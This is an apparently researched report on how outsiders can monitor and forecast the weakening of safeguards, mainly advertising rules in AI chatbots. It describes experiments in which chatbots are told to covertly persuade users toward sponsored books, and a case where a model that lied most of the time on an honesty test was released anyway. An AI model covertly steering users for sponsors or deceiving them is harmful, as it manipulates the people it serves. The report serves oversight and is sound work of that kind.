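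Observations of live products are realistic but harder to interpret. *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that identical products cost 21.6% more on average in Google's AI Mode than in its ordinary search. According to *Google's AI Mode Shows You Pricier Products Than Search Does* (The AI Downside, 2026), the figures came from a company that sells tools to merchants, and prices differed for only 38.1% of the matched products. Google responded that both services use the same product data. The gap might exist because the two services select different sellers, so it doesn't establish that Google raised prices or favoured anyone for money.

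### Whether users notice

People are poor at noticing promotion in a conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated one book in five as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

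| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if the participant noticed no bias. Most participants scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants, only 22.3% noticed any steering, but those who did usually named the right books.

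The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 35.1% detection score probably understates how many people saw the labels, because the survey asked about bias, and people may not consider an openly labelled promotion biased. Clearer labelling did not eliminate the persuasion in this experiment, though it seemed to reduce clicks in Edelman and Gilchrist's search experiment.

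Placing sponsored books first, without persuasion, made no significant difference compared with search. ChatGPT's separate advertisements are closer to that condition than to the persuasive chatbot. Allowing advertising into the answer itself would pose the larger risk.

An earlier experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that about half noticed no advertisements even when the chatbot disclosed them. Adding the advertisements lowered models' scores by only about 2% on some standard tests, so a company that tracked only the quality of answers might barely notice the change. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that many participants felt the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

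User complaints are a weak signal of commercial influence, and software may detect it better. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained programs to locate advertisements in generated answers. The larger programs still worked when the style of advertising changed, but the small ones that could run easily on a phone did not. All the advertisements were artificial, and a program that looks for inserted promotions would miss subtler slanting of an answer.

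### A monthly check

A university or consumer group could monitor a deployed assistant with a fixed routine:

- Write 400 shopping questions that name no brand, such as "Which pushchair is best for a small flat?"
- Before the first run, list the brands that advertise in the assistant and a set of similar brands that don't.
- Each month, ask every question four times through the ordinary app, starting a new conversation each time.
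- Record whether the answer recommends a brand from the advertisers' list, using one fixed version of the judge and checking a sample by hand.
- Compare the result with the first month as well as the previous one.

The number of answers needed depends on the starting rate. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each month needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

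For a rise of five percentage points, this gives:

| First month | Later month | Answers needed in each month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,091 |
| 47% | 52% | 1,566 |

Four hundred questions asked four times each give 1,600 answers, enough for every row if the answers are independent. They are not fully independent, because a change may affect answers about pushchairs but not printers. If the true change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the chance of detecting an average rise from 47% to 52% falls to about 69%. With 100 questions asked 16 times each, the chance would be only 47%, so adding questions helps more than adding repeats.

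Twelve independent comparisons a year would also have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A threshold strict enough to reduce that chance to about 5% would raise the number of answers needed in the last row to roughly 2,740. Detecting a one-point rise from 47% would take about 39,000 answers a month, but five such rises add up to a shift large enough to detect by comparison with the first month.

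This design most often misleads when the model is updated. A new model may recommend different brands because it learned from newer reviews. Maier and colleagues suspect that updates explain why GPT-4o favoured sponsors less in their tests than in the original ones, since several versions have had that name. If brands that don't advertise rise as much as those that do, advertising is an unlikely cause. Researchers can also ask the same questions on an ad-free paid plan, but this would miss a bias built into a model that both plans share.

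Personalisation makes testing harder, because new accounts have no history and may get answers that few real users see. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes 325,000 tests on 13 models by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University. The flights that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor ones. Monitors could build accounts with different histories, as Friedler and colleagues did for their audit of ChatGPT's advertisements, but they would need a full sample for each kind of account.

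The company might also recognise the test accounts, which ask the same 400 questions every month and never do anything else. It could then give them less commercially influenced answers, or its defences against automated traffic could unintentionally change the answers they receive. Volunteers who ask some of the questions from their own accounts would be harder to spot. Replacing a quarter of the questions each month would also help, but after a year few of the original questions would be left to compare with the first month.

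## Choosing leading indicators and checking them against past cases

In February 2019 Google declared an internal alarm about its search revenue, three months before it introduced a fainter advertising label on phones. The alarm might have been a good leading indicator, but the public learned of it only in 2023, so outside forecasters could not have used it.

A useful indicator has to be visible to outsiders at the time and change early enough for someone to act on it. It should be hard for a company to keep the indicator steady while weakening the safeguard. The indicator also has to avoid signaling a weakening when none follows. Pressure to sell more advertising fails this last requirement at an advertising company because it is always present, including in months when no safeguard changes.

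No candidate below meets all four conditions. The warning times come from past cases where dates exist and are otherwise rough guesses.

### Changes in wording

| Sign | What to record | Where to find it | Likely warning | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm duty becomes discretionary | Both sentences in full | Saved copies of the policy | None to a few months | A "may" that reflects legal fashion |
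| A number disappears | The old limit and its replacement | Policies and their appendices | Months | A company retires an outdated test |
| A new exception | What it covers and who decides | Policies, help pages, guidance for staff | Weeks to a year | A medical block that no longer covers toothbrushes |
| "Currently" or "at launch" | The limit that the word qualifies | Launch announcements | Three to nine months at OpenAI | A "current" ban that never ends |

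Zhu ranks verbs by how firmly they bind a company. "Must" and "will" are at the top, followed by "aim to" and "expect to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". A change to a weaker verb is easy to search for. For example, one developer promised that its safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing, but later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Small words also change for mundane reasons. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared 74 versions of AI developers' privacy policies and found that OpenAI had removed the "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy and later put it back. They counted 3,463 edited sentences, or roughly 50 per revision, so a forecaster who treated every edit as a warning would get warnings constantly.

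At xAI, recording a disputed exception to a safety limit would have given ten months' warning before the company dropped the limit. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. According to Zhu, xAI replaced the numerical limit in June 2026 with a general statement about acceptable risk.

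OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026. It classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cybersecurity but did not clearly apply all the safeguards that its framework seemed to require. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. The xAI case suggests that a company that calls its own rule ambiguous may be about to rewrite it, though OpenAI could make its rule clearer without weakening it.

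A company's own notice is the clearest sign of a change, but it usually comes late. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) describes 14 updates at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, most of them from the second half of 2025. The companies gave no advance notice of seven. Going by the study's dates, they gave between 13 and 70 days' notice of the other seven, with a median of 30. (The study lists YouTube's use of age estimation as having 30 days' notice or more, but the dates it gives are only 15 days apart.) Open Terms Archive picked the examples to show a range of practices, so the usual share without notice may not be half. Some of the updates made rules stricter, such as LinkedIn's ban on political advertisements.

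### Changes in the product

| Sign | What to record | Where to find it | Likely warning | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option or changed default | Every setting on a new account | Fresh accounts, once a month | Up to nine months | Facebook's stricter default of 2014 |
| A smaller or fainter label | Size, contrast, wording and position | Screenshots on phones and desktops | Eight months at Google | Google's 2010 label, smaller but with a clearer word |
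| More advertisements per session | Advertisements per 100 answers to fixed questions | Repeated tests | Unknown | Extra advertising before Christmas |
| Extra steps to opt out | Screens and clicks needed to switch something off | Fresh accounts | Often none | A redesign that moves every setting |

Facebook's change of December 2009 had several early signs. In March 2009 the company began letting users share posts with "everyone". By July it was testing a control that put this choice in the box where people write their posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook simplifies its privacy policies* (2009). The article also pointed to competition from Twitter. InformationWeek's *Facebook Simplifies Privacy Settings* argued the same month that Facebook was encouraging openness because it could not make money from private information.

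Facebook assured users in July that their settings would stay the same until they changed them. In December it made all users go through a "transition tool". EFF reported that the tool preselected "everyone" for posts, even for users whose default had been "Your Networks and Friends". A forecaster who noticed the new "everyone" option in March would have had nine months' warning. But adding the option did not itself weaken users' privacy, and many companies add options that they never make the default.

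Extra steps to opt out are useful to count because few people opt out even when they can. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had stopped companies from training models on their data. In December 2009 Facebook removed a setting that had kept people's information from their friends' apps. It argued that very few people had used the setting, but by its own account its privacy settings had been confusing. When a control is hard to find, low use doesn't show that people don't want it.

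These counts are more useful as measurements of erosion than as warnings. By the time an opt-out needs five clicks instead of two, the company has already weakened it. The count may still help predict the next step, such as removing the opt-out.

### Signs from inside the company

| Sign | What to record | Where to find it | Likely warning | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More revenue from advertising | Share of total revenue, each quarter | Company accounts | Years | A high share that has been stable for a decade |
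| A revenue or engagement target | The measure, the figure and the deadline | Interviews, leaks, court exhibits | Months | A target met by expanding to new countries |
| A share listing or need for funding | Filing dates and cash needs | Filings, financial press | Months to years | A listed company that tightens a default, as Facebook did in 2014 |
| Less time for testing | Days between a release and its published safety tests | Model cards, which describe a model and its tests | Unknown | Full testing, published late |
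| Departures of safety staff | Leavers, team size and stated reasons | Public statements, press | Two months in one case | Ordinary turnover |

PPC Land reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares while pursuing its advertising revenue target for the year. Both are good reasons to watch OpenAI closely, but they don't help much to predict when a particular advertising rule will be weakened, because the pressure lasts all year and applies equally to every rule.

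Testing time is hard to observe from outside, so the gap between a release and its published test results has to serve as a proxy. Gallagher describes how Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that the older model's safety evaluations applied, then added that it had run further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public went seven days without the relevant test results, though Google may have run the tests on time.

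Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI about two months before the company ended its default block on advertisements near medical advice. She issued a specific public warning when she left, which makes her resignation more informative than a count of departures. But researchers often leave AI companies, and one resignation followed by one weakened safeguard doesn't show that resignations predict erosion.

### Rivals, regulators and politics

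| Sign | What to record | Where to find it | Likely warning | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's move | What the rival launched and which safeguard it puts under pressure | Launch announcements, trade press | Five to nine months at Facebook | A rival that competes by offering more privacy |
| Lapsed enforcement | Date of the last fine, inspection or follow-up letter | Regulators' lists of cases | Months | Companies that comply without reminders |
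| Political signals | Elections, subpoenas and official demands, with the direction they push | Official records, press | Six weeks at YouTube | An order that does not apply to the rule in question |

Tao and colleagues matched privacy policy edits with industry events. Edits tied to new products mostly appeared when the product launched, so they gave no warning. For example, the French company Mistral had stated that it did not collect private or customer data, but it replaced that statement with a description of its data collection when it launched its product in December 2023. A forecaster would have done better following news of the upcoming product than waiting for the policy to change.

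Fuller disclosure often follows official action, after a delay. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI expanded its policy about a month later. In August 2024, Irish regulators went to court over data from X, and xAI added a section for Europeans to its policy nearly three months later. A 2023 American executive order on AI had no visible effect on the policies, perhaps because it mostly targeted federal agencies. Tao and colleagues stress that these are correlations.

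Complaints can take much longer to have an effect. *Social Networking Privacy*, by the privacy group EPIC, traces Facebook's 20-year consent order to complaints that EPIC and others made in 2009 and 2010. The FTC took almost two years to act on the first of them.

Lapsed enforcement is easy to mistake for success. The FTC issued no fines after either of its letters on search advertising, but ad labels stayed fairly good for years after the first letter and soon got fainter after the second. The absence of fines is therefore a useful indicator only when combined with a measurement of the labels.

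### The signs before 16 past changes

The next table covers eight changes that weakened a safeguard at Facebook, Google or YouTube and eight that strengthened one. A sign counts if outsiders could see it, it pointed towards a weaker safeguard, and it appeared in the 12 months before the change. Signs in the wording or the product must also concern the safeguard that changed. "None" means the histories in the earlier sections contain no such sign, although one may have existed.

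| Change | Sign in the wording | Sign in the product | Rival or political sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakened** | | | |
| Facebook's public defaults, December 2009 | "Publicly available" in the November policy, weeks | "Everyone" option, nine months | Twitter, at least five months |
| Facebook's public Page links, April 2010 | December policy, four months | December change, four months | Twitter, nine months |
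| Facebook's use of tracking for advertising, June 2014 | None | None ("Like" button four years earlier) | None |
| Google's end of shading, late 2013 | None | Paler box, earlier that year | None |
| Google's black label on phones, May 2019 | None | None (last change in 2017) | None |
| Google's black label on desktop, January 2020 | None | Phone version, eight months | None |
| YouTube's end of the election fraud ban, June 2023 | None | None | None |
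| YouTube's looser guidance for moderators, December 2024 | Exception for candidates' clips, at least six weeks | None | US election, six weeks |
| **Strengthened** | | | |
| Facebook's opt-in for Beacon, after the 2007 launch | None | Beacon's launch, weeks | None |
| Facebook's simpler controls, May 2010 | December policy, five months | Page links, one month | Twitter, ten months |
| Facebook's friends-only default, May 2014 | None | None | None |
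| Google's bold "Sponsored", 2022 | None | None | None |
| Google's larger heading, 2025 | None | None | None |
| YouTube's limit on borderline videos, January 2019 | None | None | None |
| YouTube's bans on vaccine and election claims, late 2020 | None | None | None |
| YouTube's ban on gambling links, 2025 | None | None | US election, months |

The hit rate is the share of weakened safeguards that had the warning sign beforehand, and the false-alarm rate is the share of strengthened safeguards that had it beforehand.

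With so few cases, both rates need wide margins. Zhu uses the Wilson interval, which for a share *p* of *n* cases runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simplest formula, it never goes below zero or above 100%.

| Sign | Hit rate | 95% interval | False-alarm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
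| Wording | 3 of 8 (38%) | 14–69% | 1 of 8 (13%) | 2–47% |
| Product | 4 of 8 (50%) | 22–78% | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7–59% |
| Wording or product | 5 of 8 (63%) | 31–86% | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7–59% |
| Rival or politics | 3 of 8 (38%) | 14–69% | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7–59% |

The table leaves out signs from inside the company because they can't separate the two groups of changes. All three platforms depended on advertising before all 16 changes, so that sign has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Google's 2019 revenue alarm would have been a more specific sign, but it was secret.

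Earlier changes in the wording or the product seem to be the best sign, and in most of the five hits they gave months of warning. But if the sign had nothing to do with the outcome, a gap of five to two or wider would still appear about 16% of the time. Two of the five hits are also doubtful, and without them the score is three to two. Edelman's colour measurements do not confirm that Google's box got paler in 2013, and it is unclear how visible YouTube's exception for candidates was to outsiders.

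The results also depend on the 12-month window. With a five-year window, the "Like" button and Google's 2017 label would count as warnings, raising the hit rate to seven of eight. But warnings would also have preceded Facebook's stricter default of 2014 and Google's bolder label of 2022, raising the false-alarm rate to four of eight.

Several of the cases are not independent. Facebook's December 2009 change counts as both a weakening and the warning for April 2010, and Google's phone label also has both roles. All the cases come from three platforms, two of which have the same owner. Reporters also look harder for early signs after a company weakens a safeguard than after it improves one, which would inflate the hit rate.

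The false-alarm rate also leaves out the most common outcome, that nothing happens. Measuring it properly would mean recording every new option, exception and rival launch each month and counting how many were not followed by a weakening. If a sign appeared by chance in 2% of quiet months, someone following 20 safeguards would get about five false alarms a year, which could easily outnumber the real weakenings.

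### How companies could game the signs

A company that knows what outsiders measure can satisfy the measurement without protecting users. After its coding model scored 71.9% on MASK, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is presumably the share of lies.) One score just inside a limit may be a coincidence, but a series of them would be harder to explain that way, so the record should include each model's score and not just whether it passed.

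Facebook's transition tool shows how a company can game a test of consent. Facebook (2009) called the tool "transparent" and said it required people to review their settings. An indicator that recorded only whether Facebook had asked users first would have missed that the company had preselected the most public answer for posts. Monitors should therefore record which answer is preselected.

Companies can also move a promise to a place where fewer people will look. In Zhu's study, companies removed eight commitments from their main frameworks and kept them only in another document or as recommendations. Under the strict reading, the companies' accounts left out six of these moves. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document that now holds some of its promises, so outsiders can read that document's list of changes but can't check it against those versions. Companies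 may make such moves without bad intent, since they have to write separate documents for new laws.

Replacing a file without changing its version number has a similar effect. Zhu found nine such replacements, and only Meta's contained material changes. Flagging every replacement would have raised eight false alarms, but ignoring them all would have missed Meta's narrower scope. Replacements are easy to detect with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file does, but someone then has to read what changed to judge whether it is material.

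The best way to avoid missing a change is to measure the same safeguard in two ways. For example, if a company makes each advertisement larger but keeps the number constant, the change will be visible in screenshots but not in a count of advertisements.

### Where to find the records

Open Terms Archive is the best starting point for tracking changes in wording. Contributors specify a document's address and the part of the page that contains it. Software then downloads that text several times a day and compares it with the last copy. The project's current generative AI collection follows 56 documents from 12 services, and the software has checked them twice a day since 11 November 2025.

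The collection covers the versions that apply in the European Union, so it could miss an edit to OpenAI's American privacy policy. Monitoring can also stop. An earlier collection followed 48 AI services from September 2023 until 1 December 2025, three weeks after the new one began. Forecasters should save their own copies of any document they depend on.

Open Terms Archive's *Memos* explain some of the changes contributors have found. In January 2026 the satellite internet service Starlink deleted a statement that it was "not knowingly selling user information". This is a typical warning sign, though it doesn't prove that Starlink sells data. Another memo describes a change that X, formerly Twitter, made only in its British rules. A third covers a harmless clarification by the clothing retailer Shein that return periods depend on the seller.

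The Midas Project, a nonprofit, tracks AI companies' safety policies on a site called Watchtower. It records unannounced edits and looks for broken promises, as in the xAI and Google cases above. Watchtower is therefore more useful than a plain archive for spotting disputed exceptions. But Gallagher's article about the project's findings describes only failures, so a forecaster would have to look elsewhere for safeguards that held or improved.

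Commercial trackers give a sense of how much noise to expect. After filtering out minor edits, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Governance* counts six significant policy changes at OpenAI in the seven months after March 2026, and rates four as neutral for consumers and two as negative. ConductAtlas (2026) also logged a change to the language menu as an update to OpenAI's privacy policy.

Web archives are the main source for anything that happened before monitoring began. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, but only from the days when its software visited, so a change could have happened at any time between two copies. Pages also move. Tao and colleagues had to search the archive's map of OpenAI's site to find the earlier location of its privacy policy.

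*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) used the same archive to collect 1,071,488 privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, spanning two decades. It is the best available guide to ordinary change. The share of policies containing "may collect" rose by 22 percentage points between its lowest and highest levels, so a new "may" in an AI company's policy could just reflect the general trend. Updates also jumped in 2018, when a new European privacy law took effect, so an alarm based on the number of edits would have gone off almost everywhere at once.

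The dataset is too coarse to catch small steps. Amos and colleagues kept at most one copy of each policy per half-year, the one closest to the end of March or September. If the copies came from exactly those dates, Facebook's revisions of November and December 2009 would look like a single change. Their count of significant updates also excludes pairs of versions that are more than 95% alike. The median policy had 1,522 words in 2019, so replacing one "will" with "may" would be far too small a change to count. Tao and colleagues compared policies sentence by sentence, which suits this purpose better.

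Policy archives can't show whether a company does what its policy describes. Amos and colleagues found that 25.8% of policies in 2019 mentioned web beacons, invisible images that track visitors, while another team had detected beacons on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites. The two samples differ, and some sites may leave the explanation to the tracking company's own policy, but the gap is very large.

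Monitors therefore have to test the products as well, for example with the monthly check of shopping answers. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to repeatedly ask models about more than 400 social issues and record when they refuse. They report that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy. A shift in refusals might also come from a new model, so monitors should enter the date of the shift on the record sheet beside the model release dates.

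### The most useful signs

The ranking rests partly on the 16 past changes and partly on judgement.

1. **New options and partial launches.** A company often tries a weaker safeguard on one device, in one country or as an option before applying it to everyone. Outsiders can see this from a fresh account, and it came eight or nine months early in the clearest cases. It is also hard to hide, because an option has to be visible for people to use it.
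2. **New exceptions, including disputed readings of a rule.** YouTube and xAI both changed what a rule covered while its main wording stayed the same. Finding exceptions takes careful reading of help pages and guidance as well as policies, and many of them are reasonable corrections.
3. **Limits that a company describes as temporary.** These cost almost nothing to list on launch day, and they show which safeguards the company already expects to change. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, and words such as "currently" give no date.
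4. **Weaker verbs and missing numbers.** They are precise and easy to check, but the text may change on the same day as the practice, or a year after it, as happened at YouTube.
5. **Rivals' launches and political events.** They help to predict which safeguard will come under pressure. They were nearly as common before strengthened safeguards as before weakened ones, so they should move a forecast only slightly.
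6. **Advertising revenue, targets and share listings.** These are good for choosing which companies to watch and poor for predicting when anything will happen.
7. **Testing time and staff departures.** Both could matter a great deal for AI developers, but there is too little public data to know how often they are false alarms. For now it makes sense to record them and give them little weight.

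## Estimating the probability that a safeguard will weaken

The question "Will OpenAI weaken its advertising rules?" has no deadline, and two people could agree on every fact and still answer it differently. One could point out that OpenAI admitted legal advertisers in August 2026, and the other that it published a longer list of excluded conversations in November.

### Writing the question

A better question covers one protection over a fixed period. This one concerns the health rule in OpenAI's advertising policy:

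> Between 6 December 2026 and 5 March 2027, will OpenAI publish a version of its *Ad policies* that allows ads in conversations that the 20 November 2026 version excludes under "Mental and personal health conversations"?

That entry covers "a sensitive health condition involving a user, their family member, or a close friend", as well as serious mental distress in a specific person. Before making a forecast, one should save a copy of the page and decide how to settle the unclear cases.

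| Unclear case | Answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI drops "close friend", or changes "sensitive" to "severe" | Yes, unless another entry still excludes the same conversations |
| OpenAI rewords or moves the entry, or adds examples | No |
| One edit opens some of these conversations to advertising and excludes some new ones | Yes, with the stronger part recorded separately |
| OpenAI withdraws the policy and publishes no replacement by the deadline | Yes |
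| The page is offline on the last day | Use the latest saved copy |
| Advertisements appear in these conversations, but the policy stays the same | No |

The exception in the first row is necessary because the policy also lists "a serious health condition" under personal vulnerability, so OpenAI could delete one entry without opening many conversations to advertising.

The last row shows the question's main weakness, which is that OpenAI could loosen the rule in practice without changing its text. A second question could cover how ChatGPT behaves. Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, took this approach in January 2026 with a question about image generation by Grok, xAI's assistant. According to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket's trades, evidence of what Grok produced on X was enough to settle it. A similar question about ChatGPT could use a fixed set of test conversations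 about illness, repeated on the question's first and last days.

Someone also has to decide the cases that the rules don't foresee. Two people who have made no forecast could compare the old and new texts, with a third to break a tie. A similar arrangement is used for *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money. It is about whether those commitments would delay Anthropic's work on more powerful models by a month or more. The judges are the question's author and Evan Hubinger, with five more people to ask in order if they disagree. Hubinger works at Anthropic, so he knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

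Even carefully checked questions sometimes can't be resolved. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions about future events and had other agents check each draft for ambiguity and for whether the answer could be found. About one in nine remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. When an expert resolved 100 of these by hand, three had to be annulled, or cancelled, because the named source had not published the data. Bosse and colleagues put the annulment rate on Metaculus, a leading forecasting site, at about 8%. A question that depends on a company's web page carries the same risk, so the table covers the case of a missing page.

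### Questions on forecasting platforms

Polymarket has run several markets on when advertisements would appear in ChatGPT, worded identically except for the deadline. A public release to a single region or group of users would count, but a private test or an announcement would not. Struct lists the results.

| Deadline for advertisements in ChatGPT | Market's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Under 1% in the last trades | No |
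| 31 January 2026 | Under 1% in the last trades | No |
| 31 March 2026 | 37% on 15 January | Yes |

Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reported that OpenAI announced its advertising test on 16 January, two days after Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. The test began on 9 February, so traders could have argued over the January question if it had not included the sentence about announcements. The 37% comes from Dalal (2026), in *OpenAI Ads Possible In Q1, Polymarket Says*, published the day before OpenAI's announcement. A related question, on whether OpenAI would take a commission on sales through ChatGPT by the end of 2025, also resolved to Yes.

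Looser wording makes the odds harder to interpret. In February 2026, the Manifold market *Which happens first?* gave a 70% chance that OpenAI would "significantly expand" its advertising before it removed advertisements or Anthropic added them to Claude. Under the market's rules, adding a new country counts as a significant expansion, so the pilots that OpenAI announced in March for Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be enough once they started. But showing advertisements in more countries does not weaken any safeguard. One trader was also unsure whether pausing advertisements to change their format would count as removing them.

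Small differences in a forecasting question's wording can decide how it resolves. After Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Manifold resolved *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* as Yes. A stricter question, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, required a clear statement about a system "without hedging", and traders disputed whether activating the protections met that requirement. Traders on *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* also disagreed about how to interpret the same restructuring, which some saw as a clear No and others as a Yes.

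The same problem came up in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Bosse and colleagues work, judged that this did not settle its own question about Anthropic's next safety level, because Anthropic had described its overall progress without naming a model.

The Anthropic pause question shows that a market's probability can mislead even when it is clear who will judge the outcome. Manifold's traders put the chance of a pause at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. An 11% chance of a pause doesn't imply an 89% chance of erosion, because the answer could be No if Anthropic had its safeguards ready in time, if its models never became dangerous enough, or if it rewrote the promise. The question's author said that changing the commitments without making them strictly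 stronger would lead to a No. Another commenter thought that Anthropic might pause for a month or two and make only a token improvement, which would count as a Yes, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5%.

Some of these questions have few forecasters. Metaculus had three on *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which concerns a threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and two on a similar question about AI research. Estimates from so few people are closer to opinions than to market prices. The platforms' questions described here are about launches, pauses and risk thresholds, and none is about whether a particular protection will get narrower. A forecaster interested in gradual erosion has to write that question and start from past data.

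### The base rate

The simplest base rate assumes that revisions arrive at a constant average rate, λ, and that one revision makes the next neither more nor less likely. Divide a period of *t* months into *n* short slices. The chance of a revision in each slice is about λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of none at all is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ*t*). The chance of at least one revision is therefore

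*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*t*).

Southern counted four revisions of OpenAI's advertising rules in five months, so λ = 4/5 = 0.8 a month. Over three months, λ*t* is 2.4 and *P* is 1 − exp(−2.4), or 91%.

If there are 0.8 revisions a month on average and 75% of them loosen a rule, such loosenings average 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 a month, and the chance of at least one in three months is 1 − exp(−1.8), or 83%. Multiplying the 91% chance of at least one revision by 75% would give 68%, which is too low because there may be several revisions, and any of them could loosen a rule.

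Both forecasts would have come true. By 10 November, three months after the last revision that Southern counted, OpenAI had revised the policy twice more and had allowed legal advertisers. Counting the November revision, there have been seven in about eight and a half months, which is still roughly 0.8 a month. But we can't use either figure to answer the question about health conversations, and we shouldn't put much trust in the 83% even for the question it was meant to answer.

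The 75% comes from Zhu's study of safety frameworks, which differ greatly from advertising policies. It is also a share of changed commitments, not of revisions. All twelve revisions in Zhu's data loosened at least one commitment by weakening, removing or relocating it. Among revisions with at least ten changes to existing commitments, weakenings made up between 38% (DeepMind) and 94% (OpenAI) of those changes.

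Of ChatGPT's seven revisions, two clearly loosened a rule (April and late August) and a third, in July, was mixed. Using two or three out of seven instead of 75% lowers the estimated chance of a loosening within three months from 83% to between 50% and 64%.

The estimate also assumes that revisions come at a constant rate. Tao and colleagues found that privacy policy edits tied to new products mostly came at launch, which would make revisions cluster. Suppose a company expects 4.8 revisions in a quarter when it launches something and none in a quarter when it doesn't, and half its quarters have a launch. The average is still 2.4 a quarter, but the chance of at least one revision in a random quarter is about 50%, compared with 91% at a constant rate. OpenAI's advertising revisions have so far been fairly evenly spaced, with two in August and none in June or October. A forecaster should still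 check whether a launch, such as a full release of Sponsored Agents, is due.

The largest error would be to apply the 83% figure to one particular protection. Zhu traced 536 existing commitments through the twelve revisions, and 230 of them (43%) were weakened, removed or relocated. Even that rate can't be applied to ChatGPT. If each revision had a 43% chance of weakening any given rule, only about 2% of OpenAI's original advertising rules would have survived all seven revisions intact, but far more have. Developers tend to rewrite much of a safety framework at once, whereas most of OpenAI's advertising revisions changed one or two sections.

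A better base rate comes from how long individual protections have lasted. In January OpenAI said it would not show advertisements near three topics: health, mental health and politics. Between the start of the test on 9 February and 5 December, the protection clearly weakened for one of them, when OpenAI ended the default block on medical advice. One loss in about 30 topic-months gives a monthly rate of λ = 0.033 per topic. The probability that the protection for a given topic weakens within three months is therefore 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%.

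This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one event. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events, so the three-month probability could be anywhere from 0.3% to 43%. The policy's rules on who may advertise provide a rough check. They bar or restrict 14 categories of advertisements, and OpenAI has clearly loosened one and partly loosened up to two more. If the categories have been the same since March, each had a 2.5% to 7% chance of loosening in any three months.

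A 10% chance of weakening is therefore a reasonable starting forecast, though perhaps a little high. The remaining 90% could be split into 85% for no material change and 5% for a stricter rule.

### Updating on a warning sign

Suppose on 6 December OpenAI adds an exception to its help page for "everyday" conditions such as hay fever, but leaves the policy unchanged. The forecast should go up, and the likelihood ratio determines by how much. This ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or how many times as often the sign appears before a weakening as it does otherwise.

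The update is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

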